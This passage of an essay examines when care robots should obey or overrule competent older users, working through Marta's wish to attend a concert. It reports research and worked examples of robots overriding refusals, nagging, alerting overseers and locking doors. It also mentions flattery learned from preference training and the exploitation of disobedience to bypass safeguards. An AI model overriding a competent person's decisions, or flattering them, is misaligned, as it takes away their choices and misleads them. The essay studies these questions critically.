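Locking Marta's door is the closest equivalent to forced medication in her case, although forcing someone to swallow medicine violates their body more directly. The experiments suggest that most people would disapprove of locking the door, especially if a robot made the decision. They provide much less evidence about how people would judge a robot that only repeats its advice. Laakasuo and colleagues cite an earlier study by Vanderelst and Willems, in which judgements varied with whether a care robot repeated its request or gave the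 medicine by force, and with the severity of the patient's condition.

### Does accepting a refusal make the robot seem less competent?

Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, tested a milder version of the story on 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal. Lena, who is either a nurse or a nursing robot, looks after a woman at home. The woman has a physical illness but no cognitive problems, and refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. Lena then either accepts the refusal or tells the woman she will have to take the medicine, but the story doesn't describe Lena using force.

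| Rating from 1 to 7 | Lena accepts the refusal | Lena insists | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptability | 5.16 | 4.54 | 0.082 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 | 0.246 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 | 0.016 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 | 0.013 |

Participants found it more acceptable to respect the refusal, and they thought Lena was much warmer when she did. But they also considered her slightly less competent and trustworthy. The difference in trustworthiness appeared only when she had explained the benefits of the medicine. When she had described the harm of not taking it, participants trusted her about equally whether or not she insisted. Marta's robot warns her about harm, so it probably wouldn't gain trust by insisting, even if the result applied to concerts.

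Given these results, a manufacturer that tested its robots only for competence and trustworthiness might choose the one that insists, although the same people would consider its behaviour less acceptable. A robot could seem competent in other ways, such as by explaining the risk clearly and knowing what to do if Marta has chest pain.

Soares and colleagues found that people judged the robot's decision about as morally acceptable as the nurse's, whether Lena accepted the refusal or insisted. This differs from Laakasuo's result but doesn't directly contradict it, because insisting is milder than forcing. The samples, wording and setting also differed. People may object to a robot using force without thinking it should be less insistent than a nurse.

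Participants held the nurse more responsible for her decision than the robot for its own (4.44 versus 3.30, partial eta squared 0.116). They also found her slightly warmer. They weren't asked who else they would hold responsible for the robot's behaviour.

The researchers recruited participants through social networks and acquaintances. About 70% of those who gave their sex were women, and the average age was 39. Only 11.5% had ever needed health care assistance themselves, so most had to imagine depending on a nurse or a robot. However, 44% had looked after someone at home, so many may have identified more easily with Lena than with her patient.

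### Does it matter who owns the robot?

The Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank, ran a poll on Robohub that found people more willing to let a patient have alcohol or junk food if the patient owned the robot. The poll described Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who can't fetch things or cook, and Jack, who is 42, severely obese and unable to move his right side after a stroke. Respondents chose whether the robot should never, sometimes, often or always obey.

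When the patient didn't own the robot, answers mainly shifted from "always" to "never". Almost half of those who thought the robot should always obey an owner said it should never obey a non-owner. The shares choosing "sometimes" and "often" stayed roughly the same. People who thought Emma's own robot should never give her a drink said the same about a robot she didn't own.

In comments on their answers, some respondents said that people may do what they like with their own property, while others put the patient's health first. A third group wanted a compromise, such as a robot that refuses once or twice and then obeys, or one that the patient and doctor program together. But if the patient knew that the robot would always obey after one or two refusals, those refusals would only delay the patient's choice.

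People may care who owns the robot partly because they infer its role from that. If Emma buys a robot, it seems like her servant, but if a hospital lends it to her, it seems more like part of her treatment. The ACCOMPANY groups made similar comparisons, and one older participant likened letting Louis gamble through his robot to a nurse coming in and suggesting a game of poker. On this view, a hospital might reasonably object to its robot serving alcohol, because the robot would be supplying the thing that harms the patient, but that objection wouldn't apply to calling a taxi for Marta.

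The poll can't show how common these attitudes are. Robohub doesn't explain how the respondents were found, and people who answer a robot ethics poll are probably more interested in robots than most. The same respondents also considered both kinds of ownership, which may have suggested that ownership should matter.

### From medicines to a concert

Most of the people in these scenarios refuse something meant to improve their health, but Marta wants to do something she enjoys despite a small risk to her health. Louis's gambling is probably the closest parallel, because it is also a pleasure that could harm him. Many of the older participants said he could spend his own money as he liked. Others also considered how much he could lose, and were prepared to limit his gambling, or even block the website, if he might end up unable to pay his bills.

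None of the studies gave participants a numerical risk like Marta's. Someone who thinks a robot should let her go to the concert when it adds a 1 in 22,000 chance of a heart attack might hesitate if the added chance were 1 in 50. A more useful experiment would show older people with heart disease both figures and ask about each of the robot's possible responses separately. It could also vary whether the robot belongs to Marta, her daughter or a clinic.

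It would be better still to ask people who had lived with such a robot. Some ACCOMPANY participants had tried or seen the Care-O-bot, but the experiments relied on stories about the future. Soares and colleagues asked participants which of six pictured robots best matched the one in the story, and about half chose one of the two most humanlike. A person might accept one polite reminder from a humanlike robot in a story but want to switch off a real device by the end of its first week. They might also come to value reminders they had expected to hate.

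Surveys can help a designer choose how a robot should behave before the user has said what she wants. The ACCOMPANY results, for example, are a good reason to turn fall alerts on by default and explain them to the user, but a weaker reason to stop her turning them off. If nine out of ten women like Marta wanted their daughters to hear about every health warning, the designer should offer that feature, but the robot still shouldn't message Marta's daughter after Marta has told it not to.

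## Would the user fare better if the robot followed its own estimate?

Someone may want an obedient robot but fare worse with one, because people sometimes choose badly by their own standards. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked out mathematically when a robot could serve a person better by disobeying her. They argue that a self-driving car should slow down for an owner who takes over in the snow, but shouldn't let a child accidentally switch it to manual.

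### A robot that learns from orders

In the model, a person gives the robot an order at each step, and the robot chooses whether to carry it out. Both aim to get her as much as possible of what she values. Only she knows what that is, but the robot can learn about it from her orders.

The value of an option is a weighted sum of its features,

*R* = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

For a concert, the features φ might be the music, the tiring journey and the medical risk. The weights θ are how much each matters to her. She tends to order the best option but sometimes makes mistakes, and bad mistakes are rarer than slight ones. The probability that she orders an option worth *R* is proportional to exp(*R* ÷ β). She almost always gives the best order if β is close to zero, and orders at random if it is very large.

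One robot carries out every order. Another estimates the weights from all her orders so far and then does whatever scores best on its estimate, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Milli and colleagues compare such robots on two measures:

- Obedience is the probability that the robot does what she ordered.
- The robot's advantage is the expected value of what it does minus the expected value of what she ordered. (They call this "autonomy advantage", but they mean the robot's independence, not the person's autonomy.)

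A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so a robot can improve on the user's orders only by sometimes disobeying. If its model of her is correct and each decision is independent of the next, the best possible robot's advantage is never negative. This robot obeys every order only if she never makes a mistake. As it learns, it comes to obey only the orders that are best. Its advantage can eventually be larger with an erratic user, but it learns more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

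A robot could outdo the person it learns from because her mistakes are random in the model, so they tend to cancel out over many orders. If Marta had booked an aisle seat 19 times and then asked for one in the middle of a row, the robot could reasonably suspect a mistake. It would have much less evidence for doubting her choice if she asked to hear a singer she had never heard live.

The best possible robot's behavior also depends on how erratic it assumes she is. A simpler robot, which chooses the weights that make her past orders most probable, behaves the same even if that assumption is wrong. At her first order, when it has the least evidence about her, it is also at least as likely to obey as any other robot that estimates her weights.

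### When something is missing from the model

These guarantees fail if the robot's list of features omits something the user cares about. Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten options and ten features. Robots with extra, irrelevant features on their lists obeyed more than they would have with the correct list, and still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with features missing from their lists obeyed too little, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed.

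Suppose that, for Marta, going to the concert scores −1 for medical risk, −2 for tiredness and +8 for hearing this singer, a total of 5, while staying at home scores 0. A robot with no feature for the singer scores going at −3 and keeps her at home, leaving her 5 points worse off. It may also learn the wrong thing from her order to go. Since risk and tiredness are the only features it has to explain her choice, it might conclude that she enjoys being tired. If its designer has ruled out such preferences, it will treat the order as a mistake.

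Milli and colleagues propose a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period of, say, ten orders, and for each one checks whether it would have picked the same option as the user if that order had been its only evidence. If the answer is often no, its list of features is probably incomplete and it should keep obeying. In their simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

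The check is much less useful when Marta is only choosing between going and staying. With two different options and no restrictions on the weights, some set of weights can always explain either choice. The robot would have to watch her choose among many options, such as ten different evenings out.

Adding more features can also cause problems. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a robot may have the right feature but have learned it badly. A robot that learned about music from Marta's radio habits might not realise that a live concert means more to her than the radio does. If it added a new feature whenever it misjudged her, its list would keep growing and it could pick up spurious correlations.

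Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

### Who is right when they disagree?

A simpler example shows how much the answer depends on the robot's accuracy. On each of 10,000 evenings, Marta can go out or stay at home, and one option is better for her by her own standards, taking everything into account. She picks it 85% of the time. The robot makes its own estimate of which option is better, its errors are independent of hers, and every mistake is equally bad for her.

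| | Robot right 80% of the time | Robot right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 6,800 evenings | 8,075 evenings |
| Only Marta right | 1,700 | 425 |
| Only the robot right | 1,200 | 1,425 |
| Both wrong | 300 | 75 |
| Marta's share of disagreements | 59% | 23% |
| Obedience if the robot follows its own estimate | 71% | 81.5% |
| Robot's advantage (right = 1, wrong = 0) | −0.05 | +0.10 |

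With two options, Marta and the robot disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If the robot is right 80% of the time, only Marta is right on 0.85 × 0.20 = 17% of evenings, and only the robot is right on 0.15 × 0.80 = 12%. She is therefore right in 17 ÷ 29, or about 59%, of their disagreements, and the robot should obey her. If the robot is right 95% of the time, it is right in about 77% of their disagreements, and following its estimate instead of her choice would lead to the right option on about ten more evenings in every hundred.

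Marta's and the robot's errors may not be independent. The robot could pick up her mistakes by learning from her habits, or both could rely on an outdated letter from her cardiologist. If she and the 80%-accurate robot were both wrong on 10% of evenings instead of 3%, she would be right in 67% of their disagreements. If she and the 95%-accurate robot were both wrong on 4% of evenings instead of 0.75%, the robot would be right in 92% of them. Shared errors make disagreements rarer and more one-sided, but whoever is more accurate overall is still right more often. They also make agreement between Marta and the robot less reassuring.

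The answer can change if one mistake would be worse for the user than the other. Suppose going and staying are each best half the time, and Marta wants to go to a concert when the 95% robot would keep her in. The odds are about 3.4 to 1 that the robot is right, but it should still obey her if wrongly missing a concert is more than 3.4 times as bad for her as wrongly going to one. That is quite possible if she has waited years to see the singer and going by mistake usually means only a tiring evening. By the same reasoning, the 80% robot should follow its own estimate if going by mistake is more than about 1.4 times as bad for her as staying in by mistake.

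The answer also depends on how often going is the better choice. If it is better on nine evenings out of ten, the 95% robot objects on about 383 evenings when Marta is right to want to go and about 143 when she is wrong to. She is therefore right in 73% of the disagreements like Saturday's, although the robot is still right in 77% of all their disagreements.

### Why the robot's 95% would be hard to establish

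Measuring the robot's accuracy requires knowing which option was better for Marta, and her own choices can't settle that. A robot that copied her choices would score 100% against them while being right only 85% of the time, and a robot that was right 95% of the time would score 81.5%. A tester could ask her the next morning how the evening went, but she couldn't say how it would have gone had she chosen the other option.

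The sample would also be small. Even if the right choice were known for every evening, a robot that got 38 out of 40 right would have an accuracy somewhere between about 83% and 99% (95% confidence interval), a range that includes Marta's own 85%. Most of those evenings would probably involve ordinary visits and early nights, so they would be weak evidence of how accurate the robot would be about a concert she had waited years for.

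The robot would also need to infer what Marta wants from what she does. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and moves it at varying distances from a laptop. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to show that she does. Similarly, if Marta hasn't been to a concert for three years, she may have lost interest in music, or nobody she liked may have come to town.

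Merker and colleagues' robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells the person which ones it is unsure about, and asks for another demonstration with those in mind. In simulations and a study with a real robot arm, this recovered people's priorities better than random questions did. Marta's robot could likewise ask whether live music still matters to her. But the method starts from a list of candidate features, so the robot wouldn't ask about anything unlisted, such as the fact that she first heard this singer with her late husband.

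More generally, the same behaviour can reflect different preferences. If Marta stays at home, she may prefer quiet evenings and be choosing well, or she may love concerts and be giving in to worry. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that favouring the simplest explanation won't settle such questions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) warns that the link between human preferences and behaviour is far more complex than the usual models assume, including the random-error model that Milli and colleagues use. The paper analyses how far a person can depart from each model before the robot draws the wrong conclusion.

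Marta may also be more reliable than she looks. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a person who can't rank two options because she finds them incomparable. If she has to choose repeatedly, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes she always has a definite preference will count some of these choices as mistakes. Marta might waver like this between a concert and an evening with her daughter without ever choosing badly.

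It isn't obvious what counts as the right answer. Grill observes in *Respect for what?* that a person may choose one thing, prefer another, and might prefer a third if she lost her false beliefs. He thinks others should respect both her choices and her preferences, with some priority for informed and coherent preferences. Scoring a robot only on the preferences it attributes to a better-informed Marta would therefore leave out part of what Grill thinks it should respect.

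### Robots that stay uncertain

Researchers call this kind of problem an assistance game. A human and an assistant share a goal that only the human knows at the start. An assistant that is unsure of the goal has reason to accept the human's corrections, because they are evidence of what she wants.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) applied this approach to a Minecraft-like environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. That is an advance, but what an evening means to someone is harder to represent than a goal in a computer game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preferences change over time but fixes their sequence before the game begins, so it doesn't cover a robot that pesters Marta until she loses interest in concerts. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) assumes that the human knows her own objective, but Marta may not know whether this singer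 will still move her.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the human can make mistakes, the robot must explicitly represent its uncertainty about what she values to remain under her supervision. They acknowledge work by Garber and colleagues showing that such guarantees can fail when the human and the robot hold different beliefs about the world. For example, Marta and her robot might want the same things for her but disagree about the condition of her heart. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) recommends that an assistant stay uncertain about a person's condition as well as her preferences, and keep ways open for her to correct, redirect or stop it.

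The robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to defer to Marta, but that reason weakens as it becomes surer of what is best for her, because it then learns less from her refusal. If it were almost certain and thought her prone to mistakes, it would have little reason left to obey her.

### Counting her options

Another approach is for an assistant to increase what a person can do, without guessing what she wants. Researchers call this empowerment and measure it by how much her actions can influence what happens next. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a programming assistant to write only the predictable parts of a program and stop when the programmer had a real choice to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a conventional assistant 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them 31% more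 often.

Marta's robot could similarly handle the taxi and the tickets but leave her to decide whether to go. However, predictability is a poor test of which decisions to leave to her. If she never misses this singer, the robot can easily predict that she will go, but the decision still matters to her.

Obeying every request doesn't necessarily give people more control either. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tested AI assistants and found signs that training them to follow instructions can conflict with supporting human agency. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, concludes that systems tuned to satisfy users in the short term may weaken users' control in the long term.

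A robot that maximised Marta's options over her whole life might keep her at home to protect her future ones. If a heart attack would shorten her life by ten years, she would lose about 3,650 evenings. At an added risk of 1 in 22,000, she would lose 0.17 of an evening on average by going and a whole evening by staying in, so the robot should let her go. At 1 in 50, she would lose 73 evenings on average by going, and the robot would keep her in. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a goal that combines people's power fairly across a population and over time. Whether such a goal protects Marta's choice would depend partly on how much weight it gives this Saturday relative to later years.

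### Is deciding for herself a term or a limit?

The disagreement table counts only whether Marta ends up with the better evening. It gives no value to her deciding for herself, though experiments suggest that people value this. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found that a large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond any benefit it brought them. In experiments in France and Japan, *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) found that the only significant motive was a desire for self-reliance, not for power or independence from others. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites a study in which people rejected far more accurate algorithms unless they could slightly adjust the result.

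A designer could add this value to the calculation as another term. Let *D* be the difference in value between the better evening and the worse one, and *V* the value to Marta of deciding for herself. When she and the 95% robot disagree, overruling her raises the chance of the better evening from 23% to 77%. The robot should therefore overrule her only if

0.54 × *D* > *V*.

If *V* is 0.6 × *D*, the robot should obey the user. But if the stakes double and *V* stays the same, it should overrule her. With a larger *V*, the robot should still overrule her, but only at higher stakes.

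The robot would also struggle to learn *V*. It can't infer *V* from Marta's orders, because she is deciding for herself whichever order she gives. And if *V* is just how much she enjoys being in charge, an easygoing user gets less protection than an equally competent stubborn one.

The alternative is to treat her decision as a limit on what the robot may do. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, describes Bob, a competent patient who refuses a feeding tube after a stroke. His doctor takes his refusal seriously, weighs it against the benefits and operates anyway. Groll calls this paternalistic, and argues that the doctor could disrespect Bob even if his refusal had outweighed the benefits and she had not operated. She would still have treated his will as "substantially decisive", meaning the weightiest of several considerations. On Groll's view, a competent person's will should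 be "structurally decisive", meaning that it settles the question of that person's own good and isn't weighed against other considerations. An incompetent patient's wishes still count, but only as one consideration among others.

Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, applies a similar idea to a case much like Marta's. Fatima loves loud concerts and ignores her doctors' warnings that she may lose her hearing. She can get to one only in her friend Rob's car, so he hides his keys. Groll argues that this wrongs her even though the keys are his. In his view, only a competent person herself may act solely or overridingly for her own good without anyone's authorisation. A robot that refuses Marta a taxi purely for her health would wrong her in the same way. Groll calls such acts wrong "pro tanto", meaning that other reasons could outweigh the wrong, so a limit needn't be as absolute as Feinberg's.

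Benavoli and colleagues show how a limit could work in software, although their example is an instruction to shut down. They first consider giving the robot a fixed bonus for complying, but a bonus large enough for one task may be too small when many are at stake. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because every compliant option then scores infinity and the robot can't choose between them. They instead compare options on compliance first, and on usefulness only if they tie. Marta's robot would first rule out anything that defeats her decision to go. It could then choose a taxi over a long walk to the bus stop because the taxi is easier on her heart.

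Strict priorities can go badly wrong if the top rule is vague or concerns uncertain harms. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot forbidden to kill might refuse to drive, since any journey carries some chance of a fatal accident. A robot told "Never let Marta come to harm" would keep her indoors for good. The rule "Don't defeat her competent, informed decisions about her own life" is clearer, but under it a slight decline in her competence could turn her wish from the deciding factor into one consideration among several.

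*Positive Alignment* (2026) leaves open when an AI system may resist a person's stated preferences for the sake of her longer-term flourishing. The robot's estimates are hard to check, which is a practical reason to prefer a limit while Marta is competent. If the robot mistakenly put the added risk at 1 in 50, that risk could easily outweigh any reasonable value of *V*, and the robot would keep her at home. With a limit, she would hear a mistaken warning but could still go to the concert.

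## How can a robot be built to advise without taking over?

A rule against defeating Marta's competent decisions limits what the robot may do after she refuses its advice, but it still has to do something, such as remind her again, tell someone, drop the subject or book the taxi. Several research groups have built or simulated robots that choose among responses like these, mostly for people who don't take their medicine.

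### A robot that weighs duties

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, programmed a small humanoid robot called Nao to remind patients about their medicine. In their Scientific American article *Robot Be Good*, they explain that Nao can find a patient, bring her the medicine, talk to her and email an overseer, typically a doctor. It balances its duties to help her benefit from the medicine, prevent harm and respect her autonomy. The Andersons assume she is a competent adult and say the robot could violate her autonomy by reminding her too often or notifying the overseer too soon.

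The overseer tells the robot when the medicine is due, the most harm that missing it could do and how long that harm would take to develop. The overseer also enters the most good the medicine could do and how long that benefit would take to disappear. As time passes, the robot recalculates how far each possible action satisfies or violates its duties. It reminds the patient when its ethical principle ranks reminding above not reminding, and emails the overseer only when the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit. If missing a painkiller would only make the patient slightly less comfortable, the robot can accept her refusal.

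A later version of the Andersons' Nao has six possible actions and seven duties. The table shows how the actions score on four of those duties when a reminder is due. A positive score means that the action satisfies the duty, and a negative score means that it violates it. Every action scores zero on the other three duties, which include preventing harm.

| Action | Keep commitments | Stay ready for work | Do good | Respect autonomy |
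|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind the patient | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Charge its battery | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Look for other tasks | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Engage with the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn the patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The robot reminds the patient. Reminding her scores two points higher than notifying the overseer on both commitments and autonomy, but one point lower on readiness. The robot applies a principle that a program has learned from examples, rather than adding up these differences.

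Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, illustrate the learning with a car that can take control from its driver. In one example, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and ethicists say the car should leave her alone. That scores two points more for autonomy than taking over would, and the same for staying in lane. In another, she keeps drifting out of her lane, and they say the car should take over. That scores two points more for staying in lane and two fewer for autonomy. From these two cases the program concludes that one action is better than another if

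(Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1,

where Δ is the first action's score minus the second's. The last part lets the car override the driver for a one-point gain in lane-keeping, however much autonomy she loses. The program starts with the most general principle and narrows it only as far as the examples require, so two examples can produce a very sweeping rule. Ethicists can narrow it by adding cases.

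For medicines, the program learned that the robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or severely violate the duty to promote her welfare. The robot can challenge her decision by reminding her again or notifying the overseer. The Andersons rule out forcing anyone to take medicine, and they consider another attempt to change her mind only a minimal violation of her autonomy.

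This principle could easily go wrong with the concert. The overseer enters how bad the harm could be and how quickly it could develop, but not how likely it is. The worst that could happen to Marta is a fatal heart attack, so the robot might email her doctor about a risk of 1 in 22,000 as readily as about a missed dose of a vital drug. The overseer also has nowhere to enter the pleasure Marta would get from hearing the singer.

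The Andersons also say that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Philosophers disagree about overruling competent adults, so this rule would stop the robot from overruling Marta. But someone still has to decide, and the robot's designers must specify who. On Saturday, it should be Marta rather than the overseer.

An explicit principle makes the robot easier to check, because a designer can trace a decision back through the principle to the cases that produced it. If the robot emailed Marta's doctor about the concert, the designer could find the missing probability and correct the omission. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) ran this kind of design in both a simulated and a real eldercare robot. In *Towards a principle-based healthcare agent*, Anderson, Anderson and Anderson hold the human designers responsible for what such robots do.

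### A robot with adjustable values

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, argue that one set of ethical rules won't suit every care environment. Their simulated robot has separate settings for how much it values a resident's autonomy, how much it values her wellbeing, and how much risk it tolerates. It also has two fixed rules. It must obey the resident, and it must report her to a care worker if she acknowledges a reminder but doesn't take her medicine. The robot may break a rule only if stored opinions from an experienced care practitioner support doing so and the result fits its settings.

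In the simulation, the resident snoozes the reminder, then acknowledges it without taking the medicine. The robot can alert an offsite care worker, remind the resident again, or record the missed dose and start again. Ramanayake and Nallur ran six cases with four robots that differed only in their settings. The drug was a painkiller, a blood pressure medicine or insulin, and the resident had previously missed no doses or two in a row.

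| Case | Autonomy first, avoids risk | Autonomy first, accepts risk | Moderate on everything | Wellbeing first, accepts risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller, none missed before | Keeps reminding | Reminds, then records | Reminds, then records | Reminds, then alerts |
| Painkiller, two missed before | Keeps reminding | Reminds once, then records | Keeps reminding | Alerts at once |
| Blood pressure medicine, none missed before | Reminds, then alerts | Reminds, then alerts | Reminds, then alerts | Alerts at once |
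| Blood pressure medicine, two missed before | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once |
| Insulin, in either case | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once |

The settings therefore made a difference when little was at stake, but not when the practitioner's opinion and the fixed rule both favoured an alert. Two ethicists rated each robot's behaviour in each case from 1 to 5. Of their 48 ratings, 47 were 3 or higher. The exception was a 2 for the moderate robot, which kept asking the resident to take a painkiller. The same ethicist gave only a 3 to the two autonomy-first robots for reporting two missed doses of the blood pressure medicine. This ethicist expected robots with those settings to give more weight to autonomy, even against the expert's opinion.

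A robot with a high setting for autonomy can also nag. The cautious autonomy-first robot kept reminding the resident about the painkiller because it rated recording the missed dose as too risky. For autonomy, obeying the resident scores 1, recording the dose 0.5, reporting her −0.7 and physically restraining her −1. The *f*th follow-up reminder scores −0.1 × *f*, so the first scores only −0.1, but the seventh is as bad as reporting her. If the robot mentioned the livestream to Marta at all 17 meals before the concert, the last mention would score −1.7, which is worse than restraining her. Repeated advice is a burden, but it isn't worse than being held down, so the formula can't be right for a long series of reminders.

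The simulated resident also can't refuse a reminder, only snooze or acknowledge it, so the robot can't tell whether she has forgotten the medicine or decided against it. Marta needs to be able to say "No, I've decided", and the robot needs to treat that differently from silence.

Ramanayake and Nallur imagine care facilities choosing the robot's settings. That may suit a nursing home that has to decide when to alert its staff, but in a private home the person whose autonomy is at stake should choose. Even then, a single character profile may not be enough. Marta might want frequent reminders about her tablets and none about her evenings out, and Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that one profile can't produce every such combination.

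### How much help is too much?

Wilson's earlier work treats autonomy as a matter of giving the right amount of help. *Towards a Computational Model of Dignity to Guide Autonomous Assistive Robots* (Wilson and Tickle-Degnen, 2018) discusses a robot that helps someone sort pills into a weekly grid. It uses an occupational therapy scale with nine levels of assistance, from a few words of support to doing the whole task. After the person's first mistake, the robot might estimate her need at level 2 and say that she seems to have made a mistake somewhere. If she hesitates and looks to the robot for guidance, it might raise its estimate to level 3 and suggest moving Tuesday's blue pill.

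They estimate her autonomy as

autonomy = (*c* − |need − assistance|) ÷ *c*,

where *c* is the largest possible gap between need and assistance. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, so too much help and too little are equally bad. The paper gives no value for *c*. If no help counts as level 0, the largest gap on a nine-level scale is 9. For someone who needs level 3 help:

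- Level 3 help gives (9 − 0) ÷ 9 = 1.
- Level 6 help gives (9 − 3) ÷ 9 = 0.67.
- No help also gives (9 − 3) ÷ 9 = 0.67.
- Doing everything for her gives (9 − 6) ÷ 9 = 0.33.

(The paper's rule for choosing an action leaves out the vertical bars. Taken literally, it would always select the most help available, which is clearly not what Wilson and Tickle-Degnen intend.)

The formula is useful when the robot and the user have the same goal. It would discourage a robot from sorting all of Marta's pills when she only needs a hint. But it doesn't measure whether the user chose the task. If the robot cancels her taxi and then gives her exactly the help she needs to find the livestream, the gap between need and assistance is zero and her autonomy scores a perfect 1, even though she wanted to be in the concert hall.

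Refusing her the taxi would lower the score if the robot counted the taxi as something she needed. But giving her slightly too much help with her pills would have the same result, because the formula measures only the size of the gap. Wilson later defined autonomy to include choice, control and identity as well as independence, and he says researchers still need ways to measure how a robot affects it.

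The timing of help matters too. Wilson describes a project in which people with visual impairments helped design a guide robot. The designers rejected the idea that it should approach anyone it judged to need guidance, because they wanted people to decide whether and when to ask. Marta's robot can't always wait to be asked, since she may not know there is anything to ask about. It could still let her choose which subjects it may raise.

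### Intelligent disobedience

A guide dog learns to refuse when its handler tells it to walk into the path of a car. Roboticists call a similar ability in machines "intelligent disobedience". The machine deliberately refuses or alters a command because obeying would defeat a more important aim. *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) describes a wheelchair that brakes at a congested road while its user is still pressing the accelerator, and a cane that directs its user around a blocked route.

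They divide the process into five steps. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) applies these steps to Mohammed, an invented resident with respiratory problems and depression. He asks a robot to help him relax by fetching his bag, which may contain cigarettes, but the home forbids smoking. The last column applies the same steps to Marta.

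| Step | Mohammed | Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the lasting aims | Protect his physical and mental health | Protect her heart |
| Identify what the person wants now | To relax | To hear the singer |
| Recognise the person's plan | He insists on having the bag, so he probably wants to smoke | She will take a taxi on Saturday |
| Check for a conflict | Smoking could harm his lungs, but a refusal could worsen his depression | The concert adds a small risk |
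| Mediate | Refuse, explain, and offer gum, meditation or a talk with a nurse | Suggest the livestream, or refuse to call the taxi |

A robot can mediate by suggesting another plan, asking for clarification or overriding the command. Its choice depends on its lasting aims, so a designer who lists only Marta's heart health has largely decided the outcome in advance. If the aims also included helping her live as she chooses, the robot might not detect enough conflict to justify refusing the taxi.

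Paster and colleagues admit that their approach assumes complete cooperation and shared values. Mohammed might prefer smoking to protecting his health if the choice were his. They also admit that he might only want his bag to get his phone, in which case the robot would be keeping his belongings from him because it had misjudged his plan. The home's smoking ban is a reason to stop him from smoking indoors, but the home has no such rule against concerts.

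The guide dog is a misleading model for Marta's robot. A handler who steps towards a car she can't see wants to cross the road alive, so the dog serves her aim by stopping her. Marta knows about the risk she is taking and has accepted it. Her robot would be more like the dog if she ordered a taxi for eight o'clock to a concert that started at half past seven. It should question that order, because following it would make her miss music she wants to hear.

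Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, relates disobedience to six levels of machine independence. At level 0, a machine repeats a fixed routine. At level 1, it supports a person's task, as a grammar checker does, and the person decides whether to accept its corrections. At level 2, it handles some tasks alone and may refuse an unsafe command. At level 3, it can temporarily take control from a person, and at the top two levels it may break its operating limits or reject its whole mission.

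Mirsky's example for level 1 conflicts with that description, because the grammar checker corrects a serious error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. This is much like a robot cancelling Marta's taxi after she has turned down its advice. Calling a robot "supportive" therefore doesn't guarantee that it will stop when the user says no. A designer has to program and test what the robot does after a refusal.

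Mirsky recommends starting with cases where people and machines fully share their aims, setting clear limits on when a machine may act, and leaving ultimate control with its human designers. Leaving control with the designers protects people from a machine that behaves unexpectedly, but it wouldn't help Marta if the designers wanted the robot to keep her at home.

A robot that can disobey is also harder to secure. Mirsky warns that someone might exploit this ability to make a machine ignore its own safeguards. For example, a worried relative might tell Marta's robot that she is confused, knowing this will make it stop taking her orders. The robot should treat such a claim as a reason to ring someone who can assess her, not as proof that she lacks capacity.

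### Robots that speak through language models

Older care robots choose from a few prepared sentences. A robot built on a large language model can discuss the concert at length, so the user can question its warnings more easily, but it is also harder to predict how the robot will persuade them.

Developers often train these models by showing people two answers, asking which they prefer, and making answers like the preferred one more likely. Ashton Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this works well for tasks such as coding, where people can judge success immediately, but less well for advice about how to live. People often prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a model learns to flatter. Such a model might call the concert a wonderful idea if Marta said she was excited, but agree that she should stay at home if she said she was frightened, even though her heart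 was in the same condition.

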